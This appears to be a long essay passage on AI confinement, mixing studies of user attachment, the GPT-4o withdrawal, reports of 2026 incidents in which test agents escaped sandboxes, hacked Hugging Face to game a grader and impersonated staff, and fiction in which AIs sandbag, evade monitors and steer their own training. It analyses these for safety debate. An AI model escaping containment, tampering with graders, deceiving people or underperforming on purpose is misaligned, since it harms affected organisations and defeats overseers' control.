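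They also rated users' attachment to the model and reliance on it, from none to severe. A severely attached user might say something like "I don't know who I am without you", and a severely reliant user could not get through the day without the model. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest, so no researcher had to read private messages.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Severe attachment and severe reliance each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000, but less often than severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, which appeared in about one in 300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of one of the three kinds,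 compared with under 1% for software development.

One group of users asked Claude, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, what to write to a romantic partner or prospect. Claude supplied exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait, and the users appeared to send the messages almost unchanged. Others called the model "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. A few users later said they regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, because the words weren't really theirs.

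The first group resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's Alice, who carries out an AI's instructions. Her AI has its own goals, whereas these users brought theirs and asked for a script. The users also liked the result. In separate data from people who rated Claude's answers, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. The rate of such conversations there rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a change in the models, the users or the kinds of people giving ratings.

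These figures mostly measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what somebody did next. Signs that a user had acted against their values appeared in only 0.018% of conversations, which is probably an underestimate, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. The ratings are also rough, since the model's usually came within one level of a human's on a scale of only four. The researchers looked at conversations one at a time, so they could not see an attachment grow over months, as it would have to for chatbots to replace the story of Ava's week with Caleb.

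### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI found out how attached some of its users were. GPT-4o was then about a year old and had been the default model in ChatGPT for most people. On 7 August OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT, partly to spare users a confusing menu of models. Willison (2025) notes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. Old conversations opened in the nearest version of GPT-5.

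Many users were angry, and on Reddit the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint. One user wrote that they relied on it for creative work, emotional nuance and role-play, and that GPT-5 felt different enough to affect their work. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes another who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. On 8 August Altman announced on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for paying users and watch how many used it. By 12 August it was available to all of them, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* pointed out that people who wanted it back had to pay $20 a month.

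Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He also called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that users depended on in their workflows. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* that he blamed the company for the botched release.

About a week before the launch, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and that ChatGPT should help people think through personal decisions without making them. Willison reports that Casey Fiesler, a professor who discussed the episode on TikTok, argued that a chatbot should be more careful with questions about personal decisions, but that losing it without warning could hurt somebody who already relies on it for life advice.

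The reprieve lasted about six months. According to *#keep4o 社群新聞稿 敬請轉發*, a partisan account by users campaigning to save GPT-4o, Altman said on 29 October that OpenAI had no plan to retire the model. The account also reports that a week later, an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called the model insufficiently aligned and said he hoped it would die soon.

On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It had since made its newer models friendlier and let users adjust their tone. OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If it meant 0.1% of all ChatGPT users, that could be several hundred thousand people. Most users could not have chosen the model because they didn't pay.

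The campaigners did not think 15 days was enough notice. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), issued three days before the withdrawal, the #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". More than 21,000 people signed a petition, and one woman told the BBC she had cried over the "death" of Barry, her AI husband, according to Small's *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (2026). OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal on 13 February.

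Lawsuits may have influenced the decision. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, describes eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. It presents the retirement as a response to the lawsuits, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention them.

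### Whether the protesters were like a guard

Like Caleb when he learns of Nathan's planned upgrade, GPT-4o's users were reacting to a newer model that would replace one they cared about. Some wanted more than its return to ChatGPT. In the Chinese version of its press release, the campaign demands that OpenAI publish the model openly. Anyone with suitable computers could then run it, and no company could withdraw it. This is probably the closest any large group of users has come to asking for an AI's release.

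But users could not free the model themselves. They could only complain or cancel their subscriptions, and OpenAI made each decision. It gave way within about a day in August but refused in February, when its newer models were friendlier and few people still used the old one. In the stories, one attached guard is enough to free the AI, whereas thousands of attached users only delayed the old model's withdrawal.

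Many of the protesters weren't attached the way Caleb was. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign. Users expressed an emotional bond, such as companionship, in 402 of them (about 27%), and 93 posts combined this with practical reliance on the model. Others complained that OpenAI had taken away a tool without asking. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. The largest group, 30%, concerned users' experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI, and 11% concerned collective action.

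The comparison also fails because Ava plans her escape and recruits Caleb, whereas users may defend a model that has planned nothing. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of several generations of GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that tuning a model for emotional warmth can lead users to oppose its retirement, which would make attachment a safety problem in itself. On an AI risk forum, one commenter suggested that people might keep the models they like running, and so favour models that are hard to shut down, whether or not any model intends this. Another argued that a sycophantic model would encourage and help with campaigns for its own return, because it supports whatever the user wants.

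It is plausible that GPT-4o helped users write petitions against its withdrawal, since such a model would presumably help to write a petition about anything. But this is a guess about private conversations, and there is no good evidence that GPT-4o organised the protest or gave anyone the idea. The commenters' more modest point about selection, that a model people love is harder to withdraw than one they merely use, doesn't depend on this guess. It was true of GPT-4o for six months, even if the model never wrote anything about its own future.

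### Practical dependence

Practical dependence, like that of Alice's employers, could make an AI hard to switch off even if everybody disliked it. There was some of this in the GPT-4o protest too. In the smaller study of posts, users described the time they had spent learning the model's quirks, refining their instructions and building their work around its answers. One called losing it without notice a "huge blow to business". Altman's apology was about workflows, and OpenAI treated business customers more gently than consumers throughout. In August 2025 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it available through its API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. It did the same in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Organisations whose workflows rely on an older model can also keep certain models for a limited time,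 according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

These arrangements show that OpenAI expects some firms to have trouble changing models. They give little evidence about whether firms could stop using AI altogether, and being unable to stop would be a much more serious dependence. A business that loses GPT-4o can move to GPT-5 or a competitor's model after some expense and annoyance, so the supplier can still retire any one model, including a dangerous one.

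Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to an argument by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) about how the deeper kind might develop. In that argument, as AI takes over more work in the economy and culture, people become less central to both and lose the ability to steer them. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first with teams of humans and AI. If those teams win because they are faster, important work could drift away from what people value, even while humans nominally do it. On this account, a firm that switched off its AI would lose to one that did not, even if nobody was fond of the AI or believed anything it said. Neither group has measured how far this has gone.

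## Confinement in 2026: models that left their test environments

Developers who compete to release models still confine them for testing, partly to find out how much damage the models could do. In 2026 they also did not release some of their strongest models to the general public.

In April, Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its potential for hacking. In June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a framework for the federal government to examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what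 it was authorised to do.

A limited release restricts who may use a model, but those customers can still connect it to other software. A sandbox is closer to the sealed room in stories about confined AI because it restricts what the model itself can reach, though only during the test. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models got out of a sandbox.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures how well an AI can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. To measure the most they could do, it had switched off safeguards that normally block such work. OpenAI (2026) described the sandbox as "highly isolated", with no direct connection to the internet. The models found a way out to the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that it might hold solutions to the test.

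Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's newest public model, accounted for roughly 5%, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The report summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

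Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. The intruder's behaviour puzzled the company's co-founder Thomas Wolf, who told The Wall Street Journal that it was only looking at cybersecurity datasets, whereas a human attacker would want something to sell. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Wolf's account in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*. Hugging Face went to the police and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

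OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eleven days after the agents regained access to the internet. The next day the company connected their activity to Hugging Face, and on 21 July it said so publicly. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

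OpenAI could have known earlier. Agents had been exchanging messages without permission during training since May, and one OpenAI team saw some of this late that month. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how much it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

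### What the agents were after

To pass an ExploitGym exercise, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198.

Most of the agents had already found a way to get the hidden text by cheating. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the automated grader would also check whether they had used the intended method. Investigators who read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked found that the most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the grader worked, so as to trick it or tamper with it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check the method, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores.

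Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was rather cautiously finding out what it could do.

The terms of the outside review limited what it could establish. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, and its agreement with them excluded the quality of its safeguards and of its own investigation. They took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. One reader of the summary on the forum LessWrong complained that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for allowing an independent investigation.

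### Other models that got out

In March, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that one of their models had connected to an outside server without authorisation and was trying to mine cryptocurrency, according to ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026). In April, Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos had escaped its restrictions during testing. Sam Bowman, who leads the company's work on model safety, found out while having lunch in a park, when the model emailed him to say it was on the internet, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). In late July, Anthropic disclosed three more incidents, in which Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

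Similar reports continued through the autumn. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and OpenAI was unsure why it had written them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI for failing to contain its agents during tests and alleges more than 80 episodes of loss of control, according to the Italian news report *Gemini*, from TecnoAndroid.

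### Genies, paperclips and science fiction

Reporters soon compared the July attack with science fiction. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News called it "the kind of development once seen only in science fiction", and TechRadar ran the headline *'Science fiction that happened'*. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* used the phrase "the stuff of sci-fi" for a Reuters report that an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on getting free of OpenAI's constraints. The Irish Times wrote that such an event had once belonged to "science fiction and dystopian novels" but was no longer very surprising. The film it mentioned was *The Terminator*, in which the machine does not start out confined.

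A scientific panel set up by the United Nations described loss of control in September as a practical threshold, the point at which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The Hindustan Times contrasted this definition with "a sci-fi doomsday scenario".

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, thought that OpenAI's staff should have paid more attention to fiction. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond had suggested that the first test of any such model should be an instruction to escape its sandbox. Mowshowitz reasoned that if the model gets out, the developer has to repair the sandbox. If it stays in, either it cannot get out or it is hiding that it can, and a developer who finds that it is hiding this should scrap it. He asked whether anyone who needed this spelled out had watched and read "zero science fiction". Hammond's test is close to the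 one Nathan sets Ava in *Ex Machina*, although Nathan hopes that a machine will pass.

In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Bruce Schneier uses older stories, comparing the models to genies, which grant a wish in a way the wisher did not want. He also cites King Midas, the golem of Prague and Disney's sorcerer's apprentice. He argues that human instructions always leave something out, so if a developer forbids stealing the answers, the next model will do something else the developer did not forbid. Scalzi had used the golem in 2024 to make nearly the opposite point.

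Schneier's comparison fits what the model did better than it fits the model's reasoning. He writes that the model took the easier path because it did not understand the difference between solving the test and stealing a solution. But OpenAI published reasoning in which an agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be outside its task, then returned to its goal of finding a solution. Jeffrey Ladish, director of the AI testing group Palisade Research, believes the models knew OpenAI did not want them to break out.

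In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander uses the attack to defend the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole world into paperclips. He writes that the story had become a common target of criticism, partly because language models seemed to have no goals and only predicted the next word. Alexander thinks this was true for a while, but companies then trained their models to finish long tasks. He argues that such training teaches a model to pursue success in ways its makers did not intend. He is unimpressed by replies that OpenAI's models were only doing what they were told, since the paperclip maximiser was also following its instructions.

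This is a good defence of the paperclip story, but it does little for confinement fiction. The paperclip maximiser is dangerous because of how it interprets an instruction, and the story would work just as well if nobody had ever confined it.

Alexander was also surprised that others were surprised. One of the METR and Redwood investigators called the incident "absolutely wild" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and Sam Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander replies that Altman has read all the literature on AI risk and should have considered it the most ordinary thing to expect. If so, Altman fits Gammarino's description of an industry that knew the warnings and went ahead anyway.

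### Whether the models would have worked on people

Alexander asks whether the model would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers, a question that bears directly on the confinement story.

The July evidence doesn't settle this. METR and Redwood searched for attempts to deceive people and found that agents only rarely seemed to be trying to. In their typical example of the worst cases, an agent submitted a harmful change to a program with a misleading description. The agents put far more effort into fooling the software that graded them.

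Other tests suggest that some models would try to leave their test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how agents in tests run by a company called Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff in October.

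TecnoAndroid reports that Trajectory Labs was testing whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It told them to fetch the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and kept telling them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch's site. Epoch noticed and opened a channel where the agents could message its employees. It received 487 messages within three hours. Some agents posed as real Epoch employees, others as engineers or reviewers who needed the data.

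The researchers then moved the tests to a copy of the website, but some agents recognised the copy and got back to the real one. On 2 November, Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests of this kind and admitted that it had run some of them without Epoch's consent. It identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch had not independently confirmed this. Epoch says the agents got no private data.

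The answer to Alexander's question is probably yes, for at least one model under heavy pressure. These messages are closer to Yudkowsky's game than the persuasion experiments were, because nobody had told the agents to persuade anyone. But the agents were asking for answers, and there is no sign that any of them asked a person to set it free. The people they wrote to were also wary. The maintainer refused, and Epoch had opened its channel because it already knew that something was wrong.

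### Comparison with the confinement story

In the July incident, OpenAI had put the models in a sandbox and deliberately kept them off the internet. The confinement failed without OpenAI choosing to let the models out.

An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company monitored its coding agents carefully but ran evaluations on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. In *Ex Machina*, by contrast, Nathan watches Ava on cameras. Carelessness, which Yudkowsky left out of his AI-box game, mattered more here than persuasion.

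The closest thing to a persuasion scene happened between agents. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company's systems, and stopped. Another then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents could push one another into behaviour that nobody intended. According to a comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one agent judged that another agent's work on Hugging Face was malicious and refused to take part. Another commenter asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it.

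Nobody had to be fond of these models for them to leave their test environments. The prototype had no public users to miss it, and OpenAI shut it down, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. If anything played the role that attachment plays in the stories, it was competition. People with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that OpenAI was racing Anthropic to build the best hacking models. Some of them said the company had been warned that its training methods could lead to an incident like this.

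Ava leaves for good, but OpenAI's agents went on with the test. After the break-in at Hugging Face, they gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, counts this as a significant loss of control. Hammond and Alexander agree that the agents had not gone "rogue", a word Hammond reserves for an AI that has escaped its developer's servers and is acting to evade human control. Mythos was even less like Ava, since it emailed its developer to report that it was out.

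The models may have had some interest in freedom, if only as a means to other goals. Ladish thinks that OpenAI's model got out before it had any plan for using the internet, and that seeking freedom is almost predictable because it helps with whatever else the model is trying to do. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals give an AI the same reasons to seek access and resources. Mowshowitz thinks the incident illustrates the idea but is not a pure case, since everything the model did led towards its target. In *Ex Machina*, Ava's goal is freedom, but these agents got out even though freedom was at most useful to them.

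### Whether it was an accident or an advertisement

Some people doubted that the incident deserved so much attention. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in the ABC News story that OpenAI needed to raise money and had always talked about how dangerous its models were, which investors take as a sign that the models are powerful. Platformer's columnist saw someone on social media call the incident a marketing pitch.

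The claim that OpenAI staged the incident as a publicity stunt is hard to believe. Its models broke into another company, OpenAI failed to notice for days, and the victim went to the police. Yudkowsky conceded that a model that breaks out of its box and emails its maker to report success is good publicity, but thought that a crime nobody had asked for was not a good pitch to business customers. Alexander added that OpenAI paused training afterwards, which a company would be unlikely to do for a stunt. Thickstun's point still holds, because a real incident can still help a company that wants its models to seem powerful.

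The complaint that OpenAI botched the test environment has more merit. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor for OpenAI, told Booth that the sandbox was never fully sealed, because the models could still connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout argues that the main lesson is an old one, that even a controlled environment can contain an unintended route that a persistent agent may find. In some of the year's other incidents, developers left an internet connection open by mistake and told the models they were in a simulation.

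The test may have been badly designed. The programmer David Spies, whom Alexander quotes, noticed that ExploitGym accepts only the intended solution to each exercise and does not tell the model which solution that is. An agent that believed this could see stealing the answers as the only sure way to pass.

Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI had repaired its sandboxes several times and that the models kept finding other ways out. The employee who spoke to Booth likewise said that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Better engineering would probably have prevented this particular escape, since a computer with no connection is much harder to leave, but it would not explain why the models kept trying. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model do what its developers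 intend, as of security. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that the training had reinforced some of the cheating.

That finding also bears on a third reply, from a Platformer reader who said that the model had learned its behaviour from "Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". Mitchell made a similar point about earlier experiments. Stories may have contributed something, but a model that is rewarded for cheating can learn to cheat without them. It is uncertain how far the incident reflects on alignment methods in general. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, suspects that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, and warned people worried about AI not to claim too much before they knew the facts.

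### Whether boxing is still quaint

Yudkowsky and Soares were right to call boxing "quaint" when applied to finished products, but the word no longer fits models under test. After July, OpenAI promised more isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access, and accepted strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". The argument from competition predicts that companies will avoid controls that slow their research. OpenAI accepted them only after an accident that involved the police, and it still planned to release most of its models, so the prediction was wrong about the details more than the general tendency.

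The incident also supports Yudkowsky's older claim that a box would not hold an AI, though the models got out through a different weakness. Mowshowitz argues that no practical sandbox that lets an AI do its tasks will contain a sufficiently advanced and motivated one. This is the same problem as with Alice. OpenAI had left its models one connection so they could get the software they needed for their work, and the models escaped through it.

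The July escape doesn't refute the case for boxing made by the researcher who gave up on it in 2023, because that case rested on combining independent safeguards. OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards, wasn't watching the evaluations by default, and relied heavily on a sandbox it already knew was leaky. A box with no connections and a person reading all its output would be a fairer test, but much less useful for running thousands of exercises.

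Schneier thinks that restricting access to strong models is futile and even harmful to defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the safeguards on the leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model from China. Alexander points out that GLM-5.2 only examined the records afterwards and did not stop anything. Schneier's wider point does not depend on that episode, because he estimates that open models are only a few months behind those of the American companies. OpenAI also expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon. A laboratory that keeps its own strongest model in a sandbox still cannot confine a similar model that anyone can download.

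## Stories about AI already in use, and what they kept from confinement fiction

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), an AI that can hold a real conversation is an ordinary purchase, years before any company sold one. Theodore Twombly, a lonely man who writes personal letters on behalf of strangers, buys a new operating system for his computer and phone. It calls itself Samantha and soon goes through his email. Nobody in the film suggests keeping Samantha away from the outside world, because her job is to sort out Theodore's life in it.

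*Her* depends heavily on attachment, though it has no guard or locked door. Theodore falls in love with Samantha and panics when she briefly goes offline to update herself. When he asks whether she talks to anybody else, she admits she is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them. Soon afterwards all the operating systems leave together for an existence that people can't share. Ava in *Ex Machina* pretends to love the man who can free her, whereas Samantha seems to love Theodore and leaves him although nobody ever held her captive.

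*Her* came out a year before *Ex Machina*, so writers who locked up their AIs had an alternative. *Her* has held up much better as a prediction, since it shows one system serving a great many users and reading their private correspondence. But the company that makes its AI, Samantha, hardly appears. The operating systems decide for themselves when to leave, whereas OpenAI decided when GPT-4o's admirers would lose it.

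In *Perfect Illusion*, a 2023 essay on AI in the cinema, Hew-Low thinks the real subject is the company that the stories leave out. She argues that films about female machines have moved from machines that destroy society towards machines that manipulate people's emotions, such as Samantha in *Her* and Ava in *Ex Machina*. But presenting a machine as a person hides the people who programmed it and profit from it. Hew-Low compares the emoji that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney sent to the journalist Kevin Roose with Isabella, a woman Samantha recruits to act as her body with Theodore.

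The comparison is good, but the essay also claims that Microsoft designed Sydney to respond in ways that would generate publicity. Its only evidence is that Roose's story went viral. Microsoft's filter deleted some of Sydney's most alarming answers, which doesn't look like a plan to attract attention.

### Two ways out

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about machine learning, begins the story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) with a small act of carelessness. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook needs error bars on a result to satisfy a reviewer, so he starts another run of an experiment named HQU, in which programs compete to become better at learning. The run is too small to need ethics board approval, which would take a month he doesn't have. He goes out to the bars and then to bed.

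HQU learns by predicting text, among other things, and comes across an old web page about a dangerous AI called Clippy that wants to make paperclips. Such a model predicts well by working out what sort of character it is dealing with. HQU notices that Clippy's history would look just like its own, and puts the probability that it is Clippy at about 0.001%. It then imagines Clippy seizing the computers that set its reward and awarding itself an enormous score. Even a tiny chance of such a reward is worth a lot, so HQU's choices shift slightly towards what Clippy would do. HQU counts those choices as further evidence that it is Clippy, and the probability rises to 0.1%.

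MoogleBook runs HQU in a sandbox but gives it live internet access, because an agent trained only on old copies of websites would be much less useful. HQU finds a badly written web form, types in commands that the website's database carries out, and copies itself to the remote computer. OpenAI's researchers had thought WebGPT safe partly because it couldn't fill in forms. Branwen didn't think fetching pages was safe either, and mentions in a footnote an acquaintance who accidentally took control of a website with an ordinary page request. OpenAI limited its first ChatGPT browser to requests of that kind.

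The escaped copy, which now calls itself Clippy, assumes that whoever trained it kept careful records and is already hunting for it, so it moves quickly instead of hiding. The researcher is actually asleep, and nobody has looked at the logs. In a confinement story the AI exploits its guard's weaknesses, but Clippy overestimates its guard.

Clippy manipulates people on a huge scale, but only after it has escaped. One copy can write a reply every second, so it can keep 3,600 people arguing online with an average wait of an hour between replies. Other copies forge hateful posts to get the security experts investigating Clippy fired. Clippy only needs these people to be too busy or too discredited to stop it, so it doesn't have to persuade them to let it out or make them fond of it.

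The story also has a properly controlled AI, LevAIthan, whose safeguards work but make it too slow to help. It belongs to a national laboratory, and its builders split it into many weaker parts that must communicate in readable language, with humans standing in for some of them. LevAIthan detects Clippy and tells its overseers to push the big red button. They lack the authority, so they run LevAIthan again to check for a false alarm. Meanwhile, Clippy sends drones, which set off explosive fuses meant to cut LevAIthan off in an emergency.

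One reader on an AI safety forum asked why, if such runs were cheap, a slightly weaker model hadn't already taken over the world. The reader also thought some of the research Branwen cites did little for the plot. Branwen invites this scrutiny by offering an annotated version of the story with its references. The references make the individual steps more believable, but they can't show that all the steps would happen in one night.

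Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote an escape story for the middle of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide, a company called Galvanic tests its new model, Sable, by running it on 200,000 processors for 16 hours to solve mathematical problems. Sable has no direct internet access. It has a long-term memory, thinks better when it runs on more machines, and reasons in lists of numbers that people can't read.

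AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written by the makers of a video version, quotes the book's estimate that Sable produces more than a trillion of these lists overnight, at 100 per second on each processor. If each were worth only one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all. Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape and installed alarms for suspicious reasoning, but after an hour Sable is thinking in a way the alarms no longer detect.

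Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further the next day, strengthening whatever thinking led to correct answers. So while solving a few of the problems, it repeats the thoughts it wants later versions of itself to have. It could also prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved math problem, but holds back to avoid attention. The engineers are pleased with the results and carry out the training. Days later Galvanic sells Sable to companies, where copies of it begin to cooperate and eventually steal the eight-terabyte file that contains the model.

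Galvanic keeps Sable confined all night, then releases it in a normal product launch. Sable never argues with the engineers about its release. It only has to give them good results and withhold the best one. This resembles the case of Alice, whose employers' desire for new technology was enough to let an AI act through her. Later, Sable engineers a plague that causes cancer. The world devotes every available processor to running a smaller version, Sable-mini, which needs an hour to design a cure for each patient, so people can't switch it off without letting patients die.

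Yudkowsky and Soares begin Sable's story with the AI isolated, even though they dismiss boxing in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*. They explain in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* that the company's precautions are there "to provide a challenge to Sable". If Galvanic had taken none, readers might think that Sable succeeded only because the book portrayed AI companies cynically. They expect the most reckless real companies to be much less careful than Galvanic. They kept the confinement for drama and argument, and did not believe it was a good forecast.

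The writers also slowed the story down. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* calls it entirely plausible that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, but says such a sudden jump would have felt less believable in fiction. The video makers changed Sable so that it reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and adjusts its own training, because they wanted to show that a stronger version of existing technology might be enough.

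In a coda, Yudkowsky and Soares say that only humanity's defeat is a prediction, and that the details of Sable's escape are illustrations. They compare it to playing chess against Stockfish, where people can predict the result without predicting the moves. Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten described a "specific sci-fi story" with appropriate caveats, while The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, held that the only question that mattered was whether the book's central claim was right. By that test, Sable's story can make the claim easier to imagine but adds no evidence for it.

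### An AI with no reason to escape

Alexander had already helped write a longer scenario. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the next few years almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland has a strong record as a forecaster. The team drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called it "a detailed fictional scenario", while Kokotajlo and his colleagues say their goal is "predictive accuracy".

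*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that sells AI agents from the beginning. In January 2027 it holds back its newest model, Agent-2, partly because its safety team thinks the model could survive and copy itself if it got out. OpenBrain also wants to use Agent-2 to speed up its own research. Only some staff, a few dozen officials and many Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do.

OpenBrain therefore designs its security mainly to keep people from getting in. That security fails in February, when Chinese agents use an insider's access to copy Agent-2 in under two hours, taking about 4% of it from each of 25 servers. A copy of the AI gets out because a rival government wanted it. The White House later wiretaps the staff and orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections, in both cases to look for spies.

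By September in *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and has different goals from its makers. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape its data centre, and *AI 2027* adds, "why would it?" OpenBrain trusts it with its research, its cybersecurity and the design of the next model, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself. An escaped AI would have to steal the computers and influence that Agent-4 already has.

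In *AI 2027*, an earlier model, Agent-3, helps to catch Agent-4. Some of Agent-4's work on AI safety improves when researchers add random noise to the model, as if it had been sabotaging the work. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and China is two months behind. A committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to continue. The guards in this story know that their AI may be dangerous, and they have to decide whether to give up something useful.

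AI 2027 discusses the AI-box idea in a note on whether a machine could type something that made a person betray their country. It answers "Well, maybe!" but leaves the idea out of the plot as too uncertain. Agent-5, the successor AI, does ordinary lobbying instead. It trades favours, gives excellent advice and supplies evidence for what most of the committee already believe. According to AI 2027, the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is a much weaker assumption than Ava or Yudkowsky's game requires, and it fits better with the persuasion experiments, in which models shifted many people's opinions somewhat.

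Agent-5 relies more on its usefulness. By the end of 2027, senior officials talk to it for hours a day, and losing it would feel like working without a laptop while "being abandoned by your best friend". 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend. Even suspicious people often become less wary after long conversations with Agent-5. In this ending, its successor waits until 2030 to kill nearly everyone, because each uneventful week makes people trust it more.

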